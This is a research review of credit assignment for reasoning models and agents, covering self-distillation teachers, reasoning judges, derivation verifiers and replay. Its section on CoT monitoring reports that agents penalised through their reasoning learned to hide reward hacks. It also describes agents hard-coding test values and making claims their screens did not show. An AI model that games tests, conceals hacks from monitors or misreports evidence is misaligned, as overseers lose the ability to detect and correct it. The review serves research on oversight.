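In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern when the teacher had the full solution. In all five models they examined, the teacher differed most from the student at the start of an attempt and less and less towards the end. Where the credit falls therefore depends heavily on what the teacher has read, which is a reason to doubt that it locates the decisive step.

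### Three checks on the credit

In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three questions to ask before using such a score as credit. They applied these questions mainly to gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter model, on AIME 2025. A separate judge model read each attempt and wrote two comments on it, one helpful and one plausible but wrong. Each token's credit was its log-probability with the helpful comment in the prompt minus its log-probability with the wrong one.

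Averaged over each attempt, the token credits separated correct attempts from wrong ones about as well as chance. Their AUC, the probability that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one, was 0.505, where chance is 0.5. Adjusting for length lowered it to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A judge model with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained enough information to tell the attempts apart, but the token probabilities didn't reflect it.

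A simpler score, which compares the student with the teacher that has the helpful comment, was negative on average for both correct attempts (−0.033) and wrong ones (−0.050). *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports the same pattern for a teacher with only the answer, which gave both correct and incorrect responses a lower likelihood than the student did. The teacher's score relative to the student was only very slightly higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones (by 0.0065 for a student that reasoned at length and 0.0041 for one that answered directly).

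Researchers disagree about how much a failure on this check proves. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the average can't separate right from wrong attempts, the individual credits can't be accurate either. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, call such a ranking a coarse diagnostic that isn't necessary for useful local credit. The first argument holds for ideal credits, which add up to the log of the final chance of success minus the log of the initial one, so their total would separate the attempts perfectly. But a score could rank the possible next tokens correctly at every point while its baseline varied from point to point, and then its average could fail to separate the attempts. Chance-level AUC therefore rules out ideal credit but only makes useful credit unlikely.

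When feedback is written about the same attempt it is used to score, the score may measure only how well the attempt agrees with the feedback. Suppose a judge reads the date parser attempt and writes that the agent should not have swapped day and month. With this comment in its prompt, the teacher will lower the probability of the swap, even if the judge is mistaken and the swap was correct.

To remove this circularity, Nguyen and colleagues scored each attempt with feedback on a different attempt at the same problem. The AUC was 0.588 with feedback on the same attempt, but with feedback on another attempt it was 0.512 for one type of comment and 0.416 for a second type. The second figure rose to 0.587 when they compared only attempts at the same problem. Because that result changes direction with the method of comparison, it is no basis for credit. The weak signal in the original score may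 have come from the circularity, but the AUC could also have changed because feedback on another attempt describes other mistakes.

Training usually applies several operations to a token's score before using it to update the model. One is centring, which subtracts the average score of all the tokens the student might have written at that point, weighted by their probabilities. When the score compares a teacher with the student, this average is never positive, so centring never lowers a score. If the average is −0.2, a token's score of −0.1 becomes +0.1, so training encourages a token that the teacher had marked down.

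Nguyen and colleagues trained models with five ways of adding the token credit to the outcome advantage. These models scored 24.2% to 33.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.2% for training with the outcome reward alone. In a separate analysis, 57% to 71% of the total absolute credit fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain.

The way they combined the two signals may have contributed. In three of the five versions, the token term could be as large as 0.5 in either direction. If seven of eight attempts at a problem succeed, their formula gives each successful attempt an outcome advantage of 1 − 6/7, or 0.14, which a token term of −0.5 easily reverses.

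The same researchers also report a success with Qwen3-8B, which they trained on biology questions using a teacher that had only the correct answer. Accuracy on 50 new questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3% without a thinking phase and from 26.3% to 54.3% with one. The AUCs were 0.924 and 0.813, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the first check is a practical screen, but two cases are weak evidence for this because they differ in model, subject, feedback and training method. A high AUC can also arise without any step-level credit. If a correct attempt ends with the correct answer, and the teacher has that answer in its prompt, the last few tokens alone could separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. An auditor can test for this by leaving the final answer out of the average.

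### What happens when the answer is wrong

If useful credit depends on the content of the answer, a wrong answer should make the credit worse. Li, Xue and colleagues trained two models with a teacher that had only a final answer and changed that answer in several ways. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems after 50 training steps.

| Answer in the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
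|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Correct | 39.9% | 57.4% |
| Correct, written in another form | 41.5% | 58.4% |
| Wrong, changed by a fixed rule | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Wrong, changed at random | 40.8% | 56.9% |

Wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. The Qwen model improved by 6 to 8 points whatever its teacher had in the prompt, and the OLMo model got worse by 5 to 7. The differences between the results for different answers are small enough to be chance, especially as the default set-up uses a single random seed. Qwen's gain must therefore come mostly from something other than the answer being correct. Its responses also grew from 18,600 to about 24,000 tokens in all four conditions, so the teacher may have trained it to keep working. Robert and Qader point out that even a random training signal can raise Qwen models' scores, which is one reason to test a second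 model family.

Full solutions contain more information, but replacing them with solutions to unrelated problems also did little harm. Averaged over five models, accuracy was about 49.6% before training. When the student's practice attempts were limited to 256 tokens, accuracy after training was 50.5% with the problem's own solution in the teacher's prompt and 48.9% with an unrelated problem's solution. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it was 48.6% and 48.5%. A bare answer gave the lowest accuracy at both limits, 45.9% and 44.6%.

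The teacher's mode is another source of improvement. Qwen3 models can work with or without a thinking phase, and many experiments pair a teacher in thinking mode with a student in non-thinking mode. Qiu and Agarwal trained students this way both with the worked solution in the teacher's prompt and with only the problem. After 100 training steps, the students whose teachers had no solution were ahead by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, although the first difference could be due to chance. The students had presumably learned some of the habits of thinking mode. A developer who tested only the version with the solution would have attributed the gain to the solution.

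### Solving a problem and spotting a mistake

The teacher may still use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal gave teachers problems that the model had failed in all twelve earlier attempts, and unfinished attempts that already contained a mistake. The table shows how often the teacher reached a correct solution.

| Task and prompt | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, no solution | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
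| Hard problem, with the solution | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Attempt with a mistake, no solution | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Attempt with a mistake, with the solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

About a third of the confirmed improvements on the hard problems closely copied the supplied solution. Supplying a solution to a different problem gave almost no benefit on the hard problems and lowered the recovery rate, so the teachers did use the content of the solutions they were given.

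The teachers were much worse at recognizing errors. For each model size, Qiu and Agarwal took 200 attempts and cut each one off at two points, before and after its first mistake. They asked the teacher whether the text so far was correct. Even with the solution in its prompt, the teacher flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the passages that contained a mistake, and it judged both passages of a pair correctly in 6.5% to 13.0% of cases. Accepting every passage would have given higher overall accuracy. Formatting explains part of the failure, since 3% to 21% of the replies were unreadable and counted as wrong. But the teacher can evidently recover from a mistake without identifying it, by solving the problem again from the supplied solution.

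Even when a teacher fails to name an error in an explicit verdict, its token credit might still drop there. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They collected three models' wrong attempts at logic puzzles and competition mathematics. A grader marked the sentences with errors, and two judges had to confirm each mark. They compared the teacher's token credit at the first error with its credit at correct sentences earlier in the same attempt, in units of that attempt's standard deviation. To remove the effect of merely having a solution in the prompt, they subtracted the credit the teacher gave when the prompt contained a solution of similar length from another problem.

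When the teacher was shown the reference solution, it reacted about as strongly at errors as elsewhere. The difference ranged from −0.17 to +0.21 standard deviations across nine combinations of model and task. No combination had a teacher that both reacted more strongly at the error and made the wrong tokens less likely by a reliable margin.

When the same teachers were given a written critique instead of the solution, they reacted 0.63 to 1.20 standard deviations more strongly at the error, and the wrong tokens became less likely in all nine combinations. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error is a search, which a model can do while writing a critique but not while only scoring tokens. The experiment doesn't isolate this cleanly, because a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, wrote those critiques. When the models critiqued their own attempts, the difference was only 0.13 to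 0.54 standard deviations. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, quoted text within five sentences of a confirmed error in about 20% of attempts, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2.

### Methods that report gains

Several methods keep the teacher but limit what it decides, or give it something more useful than an answer.

**A verifier can decide whether credit is positive or negative.** RLSD multiplies the attempt's outcome advantage by a positive weight for each token, which it derives from the teacher. If the successful date parser attempt has an advantage of 1.5, two tokens with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 get 1.8 and 1.2. A misleading teacher can therefore distort the size of the credit but not its sign. In a comparison by Li, Hong and Lan on Qwen3-8B, RLSD scored 28.2% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 24.5%. However, RLSD can never give negative credit to a harmful step in a successful attempt, as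 Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, and in this respect it is no better than copying the final score to every step.

DCSD, the method Li, Cao and colleagues propose, measures how strongly the student favours the correct answer over other candidates before and after each step, and uses the change to set the direction of the step's credit. If the correct answer's share rises from 20% to 50%, its log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0, so the step gets positive credit. If the change is too small to trust, the outcome sets the direction. The teacher only divides the step's credit among its tokens. Li, Cao and colleagues report that DCSD had the best overall scores among the methods they compared and gained 8.45 points in mathematics over the untrained model. The direction still depends on the answer key. Guessing the right answer would raise its share just as a valid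 derivation would, so an auditor should check steps that announce an answer early.

Li, Hong and Lan included both the answer and another, successful attempt by the student at the same problem in the teacher's prompt. Their model scored 31.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 27.3% for ordinary self-distillation. About 55% of the credit fell within eight tokens of the place where the failed attempt first diverged from the successful one, which isn't necessarily where the mistake is. Two attempts at the date parser might diverge at step 2 because one searches by file name and the other by content, and both searches may be fine.

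Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher a critique aligned to the errors in each attempt. A 32-billion-parameter critic rewrote the attempt, copying the correct steps word for word and changing only the wrong ones. With this text in the teacher's prompt, the credit was positive on correct steps and dropped sharply at the error. The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.8% on new problems, compared with 30.6% when the teacher had the reference solution and 19.7% for GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the checkpoint that did best on them, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

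Correct steps get positive credit largely because the critic copies them into its critique. When the critic only wrote that a step was correct, without repeating it, the credit on that step turned negative. The teacher would presumably also reward a bad step that the critic copied by mistake. The credit is therefore backed by the critic's judgment, and an auditor needs the stored critique to check it.

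A method called Purified OPSD also computes the predictions of a teacher that has the solution but not the problem, and discounts the part of the signal that those predictions account for. In tests by Qiu and Agarwal, models trained this way ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, while models trained with standard self-distillation ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. This is good evidence that a solution can help a student if the training target is right.

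### Comparing what the teacher sees

Robert and Qader collect results for different kinds of privileged information. To explain the results, they propose that the information helps only if the student could work it out for itself without a teacher. The table follows their comparison.

| In the teacher's prompt | Could the student work it out? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No | Little change in self-distillation; with a stronger model as teacher, 59.5% against 63.0% without it |
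| Worked solution | No | Up to 17% lower accuracy, in relative terms, for models that think at length |
| First half of a solution | Partly | Over 20% fewer shortcuts that depend on the answer |
| Hints for each step | Yes | 71.3% against 63.0% without them, with a stronger model as teacher |
| Critique aligned to errors | Yes | 5.3 points above the worked solution |
| Criteria for a good answer | Yes | More varied solutions, small gains in accuracy |
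| Error messages and test output | Yes | 48.8% against 41.2% for GRPO in programming |

The rows come from different models, tasks and baselines, so their order is only suggestive, as the review acknowledges. The biology result also contradicts the first row, because the teacher in that experiment had only the final answer and the student's accuracy still rose by 27 to 28 points.

The last row is the most relevant to agents because an agent can produce a test log itself by running the tests. But the review and most of these experiments cover mathematics and leave out tool-using agents. Zhao and colleagues tested a longer task, video editing, with an agent they also trained with reference answers.

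### Swapping the teacher's prompt

An auditor can apply the same controls to a stored trajectory by rescoring it, unchanged, with different material in the teacher's prompt. Each version of the prompt takes one pass through the model.

1. **Withhold the answer.** The auditor removes the solution but keeps the instructions and the thinking mode. Any credit that remains comes from those.
2. **Swap in a wrong answer**, or a solution of similar length to another problem. Suppose a token in step 4 of the date parser has a probability of 0.2 under the student, 0.6 under a teacher with the correct patch and 0.5 under a teacher with a patch for an unrelated bug. The credit is 1.10 with the correct patch and 0.92 with the unrelated one, so only 0.18 of it depends on having the right patch.
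3. **Use feedback on another attempt.** If the credit for step 4 disappears, it depended on a comment about this particular edit. That comment may have been right, so the auditor should compare it with the test log before dismissing the credit.
4. **Score an attempt with a known mistake.** The credit should drop at the mistake and not at the correct steps before it. The edited trajectories from earlier tests can serve here, as long as the mistake is one the agent might really make.

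The auditor should also compute the AUC of the averaged credit on a set of finished attempts, with and without the tokens that state the final answer. If the AUC falls to about 0.5 without those tokens, the averaged credit separates good attempts from bad ones only by their answers, which the outcome reward already does.

These checks concern the score itself, so a developer may still claim that training with it works. To show that the answer is responsible for any improvement, the developer needs a second run that is identical except that the teacher's prompt omits the answer. Robert and Qader add that the runs should use the same amount of compute and the result should hold for a second family of models. Competition benchmarks also need several random seeds, because AIME has only 30 problems a year, which makes each worth 3.3 percentage points.

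## Studies of rewards that read the agent's reasoning

Many process judges read the trajectory, including the agent's private reasoning, and return a number with no exact rule or answer key to go by. Such a judge may give credit for a statement in the reasoning that no observation confirms. It may also give credit without recording what it relied on.

If a judge gives step 4 of the date parser example +1 and cites only the agent's statement that it has fixed the bug, an auditor can see that no observation supports the credit. If the record contains only the +1, the auditor can't tell whether the judge relied on the statement or on the test log. Asking the judge to explain its score helps only partly, because the judge is also a language model and its explanation may not describe what produced the score.

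### Why written reasoning may not explain an action

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the preceding text and on what the model learned in training. When an agent acts, it can use its written reasoning, but it can also use the task description directly or recall a similar case. An agent that saw the repaired date parser during training could write the correct edit regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

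Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it merely convinces a reader. (In the experiments on access policies, faithfulness meant something else, namely whether an explanation matched the policy's rules.)

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested faithfulness by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed too. An agent based on GPT-4o answered a question in written steps. A critic model then rewrote a step to contradict the original, and the agent continued from there, with new later steps and a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the similarity $S$ of the two answers from 0 to 1. The sensitivity of the answer to the reasoning is

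$$\phi = 1 - S$$

A case counts as a violation if the edit is substantial and the answer stays nearly the same. The method allows four types of edit, but the experiments only ever reversed the logic of the first step.

| Questions | Average sensitivity $\phi$ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edited first step denied that people cause global warming. The agent's final answer was still almost identical to the original, with a similarity of 0.97.

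The evidence is too weak to support Khanzadeh's conclusion that reasoning about factual questions is largely theater. The agent often noticed in a later step that the false premise contradicted what it knew and dropped the premise. In those cases the written reasoning may have mattered a great deal, since the agent used it to make the correction. The same problem arises when an agent continues after a bad edit to the date parser, because an agent that can recover will reach the same result with or without the bad edit. A stricter test would separate the cases where the agent wrote a correction from those where it ignored the contradiction.

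The numbers are also inconsistent. The paper describes 500 questions but reports an overall violation rate of 76.7% for 30 audited traces. The rates in the table can't come from those 30 traces, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more. The difference between facts and mathematics is plausible, since a model can recall a fact but usually has to work out a calculation. But its size is uncertain, and the experiment covered answers to questions, not tool calls.

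An auditor can still use the method by reversing an agent's stated reason and checking whether its action changes. If the action stays the same and the agent writes no correction, the stated reason is a poor basis for credit. If the action changes, the agent used the reasoning, but the reasoning may still be wrong.

### Listing what was on the screen first

*EVIDENT* tests whether agents that operate web browsers can support their answers with what they saw. It has 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Each task lists the facts an agent must see before it can justify an answer. For example, an agent that recommends compact furniture for occasional guests must have seen that the item can serve as a bed and suits a small room.

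One agent was asked to find out what the medical site WebMD says about burnout, and it replied that WebMD recognizes burnout as a real medical condition. But the page it had reached showed only loosely related search results, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen. A judge that read only the answer, or the agent's confident reasoning, could easily have accepted the claim.

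The *EVIDENT* judge works in three stages. It first lists what the screenshots show, including text, prices, icons and colors, without deciding whether the agent succeeded. It may not use the agent's thoughts at this stage. It then matches items on the list to the claims in the final answer and to the facts the agent had to see. Finally, it decides whether those items support the claims, using only the list.

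The table shows the results for three commercial agents in May 2026. Each column adds a requirement to the one before.

| Agent | Task completed, English / Korean | Required evidence also seen | Main claims also supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% / 81.3% | 70.0% / 70.7% | 55.7% / 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% / 74.0% | 57.1% / 42.0% | 35.7% / 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 56.7% | 61.4% / 44.0% | 51.4% / 27.3% |

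Across both languages, the Gemini agent completed 183 tasks, but only 107 of those answers had full support. A reward for completing the task would have given full credit to the other 76, or 42% of the successes. The agent never saw the required evidence in 28 of these, and in the other 48 it saw the evidence but claimed more than the evidence showed. Three people reviewed 27 answers that the judge had marked as missing evidence, and all three agreed with the judge on 25.

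Telling the Gemini agent not to rely on its own knowledge discouraged some unsupported answers but didn't make it better at finding evidence. On the English tasks, the share of completed but unsupported answers fell from 31.4% to 22.9%, and the share of fully supported answers also fell, from 55.7% to 48.6%.

The list of observations also records what the judge based its score on, so an auditor can distinguish causes of disagreement that the final scores alone would not reveal. In one disagreement with a human annotator, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge had left the relevant details off its list. This calls for better extraction. In another, the annotator and one judge model accepted search results as evidence, while two other judge models required the city's own alerts page. Here the judges need a clearer rule about what counts as evidence.

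Making the list first also improved the judgments. The judge agreed with people on 89% to 97% of trajectories, depending on their length, compared with 58% to 72% when the same model judged them directly from the screenshots.

The standard is deliberately strict, so an agent that gives a correct answer from memory gets no credit for evidence. This makes sense for prices and opening hours, which change, but it can undervalue an answer that combines what the agent saw with common sense. Because *EVIDENT* is an evaluation, it also doesn't show how an agent would behave if trained on the judge's scores.

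### When training penalizes the reasoning

Private reasoning is a poor basis for assigning credit, but reading it can be a good way to detect problems. *CoT Monitoring* (Baker et al., 2025) used one language model to read another's chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, and look for reward hacking in coding tasks. This could work far better than monitoring only the agent's actions and outputs. A weaker model could monitor a stronger one, as GPT-4o did with o3-mini.

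They then made the monitor part of the reward, so that an agent lost reward when its reasoning revealed a hack. A small amount of this training produced more capable and better aligned agents, but with enough training pressure, the agents learned to hide their intentions. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on these results, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior, because the model will learn to defeat it.

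Google later did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

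- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% drop is in the number of words, and the number of openly mentioned hacks probably fell much less. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open. If hacks became 26% more common, like the features associated with them, there were 126 at the end. With a silent share of 36.4%, 46 of those would be silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by only about 10%.

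In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A reward for reasoning that sounds careful would probably have a similar effect. An agent can earn it by adding reassuring sentences, just as it can avoid a penalty by leaving out incriminating ones, and neither requires it to change its actions.

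*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses mistakes at Anthropic similar to Google's. It warns that they could lead a model to make intentional misbehavior look unintentional, and that later models could partly inherit this habit if their training starts from such reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning, which limits the damage to the company's safety claims.

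A model's reasoning can be incomplete even when the reward does not read it. In Google's run, the model left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned at the start, before the penalty could have had much effect.

### When the derivation is part of the task

If the task is to produce a sound derivation, a reward that ignores the reasoning can reward a flawed one. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, but does so by crossing out the two sixes. A verifier that checks only the answer will reward this "lucky guess". Another model calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, and gets the right number because the two are numerically equal at that radius.

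Wang, Guo and colleagues collected responses to 2,500 problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Human annotators found that 16.98% of the responses reached a correct answer through a flawed derivation.

*PRIME* is a benchmark of 2,530 solutions to college-level problems, with labels from 18 experts. It tests whether a verifier can judge the derivation as well as the answer. Wang, Guo and colleagues also trained two models with the reward

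$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{derivation sound}]$$

so a correct answer earned nothing if the verifier rejected the derivation. For comparison, they trained the same models with the same verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, checking only the answer.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, checking the derivation raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 37.1% on the AIME 2024 competition but fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions.

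They then compared five verifiers. The more accurate a verifier was on the benchmark, the better the models trained with it performed. A linear fit on verifier accuracy explained 94% of the variation in training results for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one ($R^2$ of 0.937 and 0.920). With only five verifiers, these figures are imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the smaller model's $R^2$ runs from about 0.35 to nearly 1.

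The correlation seems to reflect how well the verifiers judge derivations, not just how well they check final answers, though five points are too few to be sure. The same calculation using just the verifiers' published accuracy on final answers gives an $R^2$ of only 0.55 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger.

GPT-OSS-120B, the best of these verifiers, recognized only 45.9% of the lucky guesses in the benchmark. CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to compare answers, recognized 4.7%. The benchmark is unusually hard for GPT-OSS-120B because it includes only solutions on which that model gave mixed verdicts in eight attempts. GPT-OSS-120B would probably recognize more of the lucky guesses in ordinary solutions.

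These results justify reading a derivation that the agent was supposed to submit. They don't solve the problem of unrecorded grounds, because the reward depends on a yes-or-no verdict from a language model whose only reference is the final answer. An auditor needs to know which line the verifier rejected and why. The experiments also don't cover tool-using agents. In the date parser example, the agent has to deliver working code, so there is no derivation to grade unless the task asks for one.

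### Checking claims against rules and engines

Kim and colleagues judge the derivation with a program instead of a language model. In their chess experiments, described earlier, the model first learned from 10,000 synthetic examples to write its analysis in a fixed format. For each candidate move, it states whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how the game might continue, and how likely the player is to win. The program extracts these claims and checks them against the rules of chess or a chess engine's analysis. A numerical claim earns full credit if it is close enough to the engine's value, and less the further away it is.

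Training on outcomes alone made the models' claims less accurate. The average error in the stated win rates rose from 0.31 to 0.45 for one model and from 0.35 to 0.73 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding correct claims lowered the errors to 0.22 and 0.29. Outcome training also reduced the average number of different moves the first model considered from 2.20 to 1.65, because the model repeated its favorite move. Rewarding correct claims raised the average to nearly three.

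The reward for a claim also depends on how well the model is doing on other claims. The weight of claim type $k$ is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1-\mu_k}{T}\right)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the model's recent average score on that type and $T$ controls how strongly the weights differ. Suppose $T$ is 0.5 and there are two types of claim, with average scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The easier type gets 31% of the weight and the harder one 69%. A correct claim can therefore earn more at one point in training than at another, and an auditor who wants to reproduce a reward needs the weights from that update.

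The reward is evidence that the claims are true, but they may still have had no influence on the move. As described earlier, rewarding claims made them much better but left the models' accuracy in choosing moves about the same. This suggests that the choice of move didn't depend much on the written analysis. A model could choose a move first and then give it the highest win rate, which would pass the consistency check.

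### What a reward can safely read

A developer can reward a claim if the agent submits it for checking and something outside the text could show that it is false. Suppose that at step 4 of the date parser task, the agent submits the claim that the parser now reads 03/04/2021 as April 3. A verifier can run the parser on that date and store the output. The credit then depends on the output, not on the claim's wording.

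Suppose the agent writes in its private reasoning that it has carefully considered every edge case. Rewarding this sentence rewards its tone. If the agent instead writes that it will hard-code the two test dates, penalizing that sentence could teach it to hard-code them without saying so. The developer should penalize the hard-coded dates, which are visible in the edit, not the sentence.

Whether text is a submitted claim or private reasoning depends on whether the developer grades it, not on where it appears. Kim and colleagues' model writes its claims in the part of the output normally reserved for thinking. Grading that part makes it a report, so the developer can no longer treat it as a candid record of the model's thoughts. A separate field for claims would avoid this, as long as the grader sees only that field. The plug-and-play verifier described earlier similarly separates the two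 by scoring extracted artifacts and ignoring the reasoning around them.

Rewards for claims also need a rule about omitted claims. Kim and colleagues exclude claims that don't apply from the calculation. This is reasonable, but an auditor should check that an agent can't raise its score by omitting a claim it would probably get wrong.

An auditor can find out what a judge relies on by having it score the same step three times: as logged, without the private reasoning, and without the observation. If the scores are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8, the credit depends on the reasoning and not on the observation. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 show the reverse. The score may also change just because text is missing, so it is worth repeating the test with neutral text in place of what was removed.

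During training, the developer also needs to detect shortcuts without relying on the agent's reasoning, for example with a program that checks each edit for hard-coded test values. In Google's run, a count of suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement while silent hacking was increasing.

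## Replaying a trajectory to test whether a step mattered

A step can earn a reward backed by real evidence even if it had no effect on the outcome, like the date parser edit whose tests passed only because a server was back up. Neither the log nor a rescored copy of it shows what would have happened without the edit. To find out, an auditor has to return to the point just before the edit and rerun the task without it.

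This method is called replay. The auditor restores the agent and its environment to the state before the step, has the agent take the original action, and lets it carry on to the end. The auditor repeats this many times, does the same with several alternative actions, and compares the success rates. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, uses four alternatives for each step and computes the contrast

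$$A = p(a) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p(a_k)$$

where $p(a)$ is the chance of success after the original action $a$, and $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the alternatives.

Suppose the edit at step 4 leads to a correct repair in 10 of 16 continuations, and four alternative edits do so in 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 16. The alternatives average 6 of 16, so the contrast is 10/16 − 6/16 = 0.25. This contrast compares the step with specific alternatives, whereas a Monte Carlo step value compares the agent's chance of success before and after the step.

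### Why the original action has to run again

Rerunning the logged action is useful because an agent chooses its actions partly at random, and the log contains only one outcome. If the logged attempt failed and a new action succeeds, the old action might also have succeeded on a second try.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how often this happens. They took failed attempts from a simulated back office, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damage reports, and tested whether a model could repair each one by replacing a single action. Their control, a "paired placebo", reran the agent's own action at the same step. The 62 failures were persistent ones, which agents rarely avoided when they restarted from an early step. Even so, rerunning the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis would have received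 credit for these recoveries.

In one case, the agent handled a customer's late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. The table shows three of the replacements that models proposed, with five continuations for each action.

| Replacement | Successes with the new action | Successes with the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected email at step 43 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 points |
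| Looking up a certain order at step 34 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 points |
| A different refund at step 42 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 points |

Comparison with the placebo suggests that the different refund did damage, though five runs are too few to measure an effect precisely. Comparison with the logged failure alone would not show this, because the attempt failed either way. Over all 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than the placebo, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

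Some training methods use the logged result instead of a rerun. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents with the logged result minus the result of one alternative continuation, so a step's credit is −1, 0 or +1. If a good edit had a success rate of 10/16 and the alternative 6/16, the edit would get +1 in 39% of cases, 0 in 47% and −1 in 14%. The average credit is still 0.25, so the method can work over many updates. But an auditor can learn very little from a single credit, and a step in a failed attempt can never get positive credit because the logged result is 0.

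### Do two sets of replays agree?

Zhang tested how well replay reproduces its own results, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the agent on ALFWorld's household tasks. Zhang took four steps from each of 43 attempts and ran the original action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated everything with new random seeds to produce a second set of runs, or bank. The two banks together contain 27,520 continuations from 172 steps.

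The contrasts in the two banks agreed fairly well in size (Pearson correlation 0.736) but less well in how they ordered the steps (Spearman correlation 0.330). The table shows how agreement with the full second bank changed as the first bank grew.

| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson | Spearman | Average difference between contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
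| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

More runs improved the estimates of effect size much more than the ranking of effects. This is probably because a few steps had large effects that appeared in both banks, while most contrasts were close to zero and were ranked in a nearly random order.

The rank agreement is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.134 to 0.517. The banks agreed more closely on steps from the same attempt. Of the 258 pairs of steps that shared an attempt, 108 were tied in at least one bank, and the banks agreed on the order of 103 of the other 150. The median rank correlation within an attempt was 0.600, but Zhang could compute it for only 29 of the 43 attempts because of ties.

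Single steps were much harder to measure. Only 3 of the 172 contrasts in the second bank had an interval that excluded zero. The contrast of 0.25 in the date parser example has a standard error of about 0.135, so its 95% interval is roughly −0.02 to 0.52. Detecting a contrast of 0.05 at similar success rates would take about 450 continuations per action. A measured contrast near zero therefore doesn't show that a step was unimportant.

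### Comparing step scores with replay

Zhang then checked two kinds of step score against replay. One came from a 72-billion-parameter language-model judge that scored each step −1, 0 or +1. The other, called implicit credit, depends on the probability a model assigns to an action when given the attempt's outcome.

The judge's scores correlated weakly with the replay results, with a median rank correlation within an attempt of 0.114 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168). Implicit credit showed no clear correlation with replay (0.019, interval −0.109 to 0.081). The judge's correlation may partly reflect the type of action or the stage of the attempt, and it was not clearly higher than the correlation for one shuffled copy of the scores.

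These figures come from replays with only three continuations per action. Over the 172 steps of the later experiment, the ranking from those replays had a correlation of just 0.063 with the ranking from the second bank. A low alignment may therefore be due as much to the replays as to the judge. The judge's median correlation with the second bank was 0.775, but it was based on only 13 attempts and its interval ran from 0 to 0.775.

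Zhang considers the judge's alignment a modest positive result and points out that failing to detect alignment for implicit credit doesn't show that it is uninformative.

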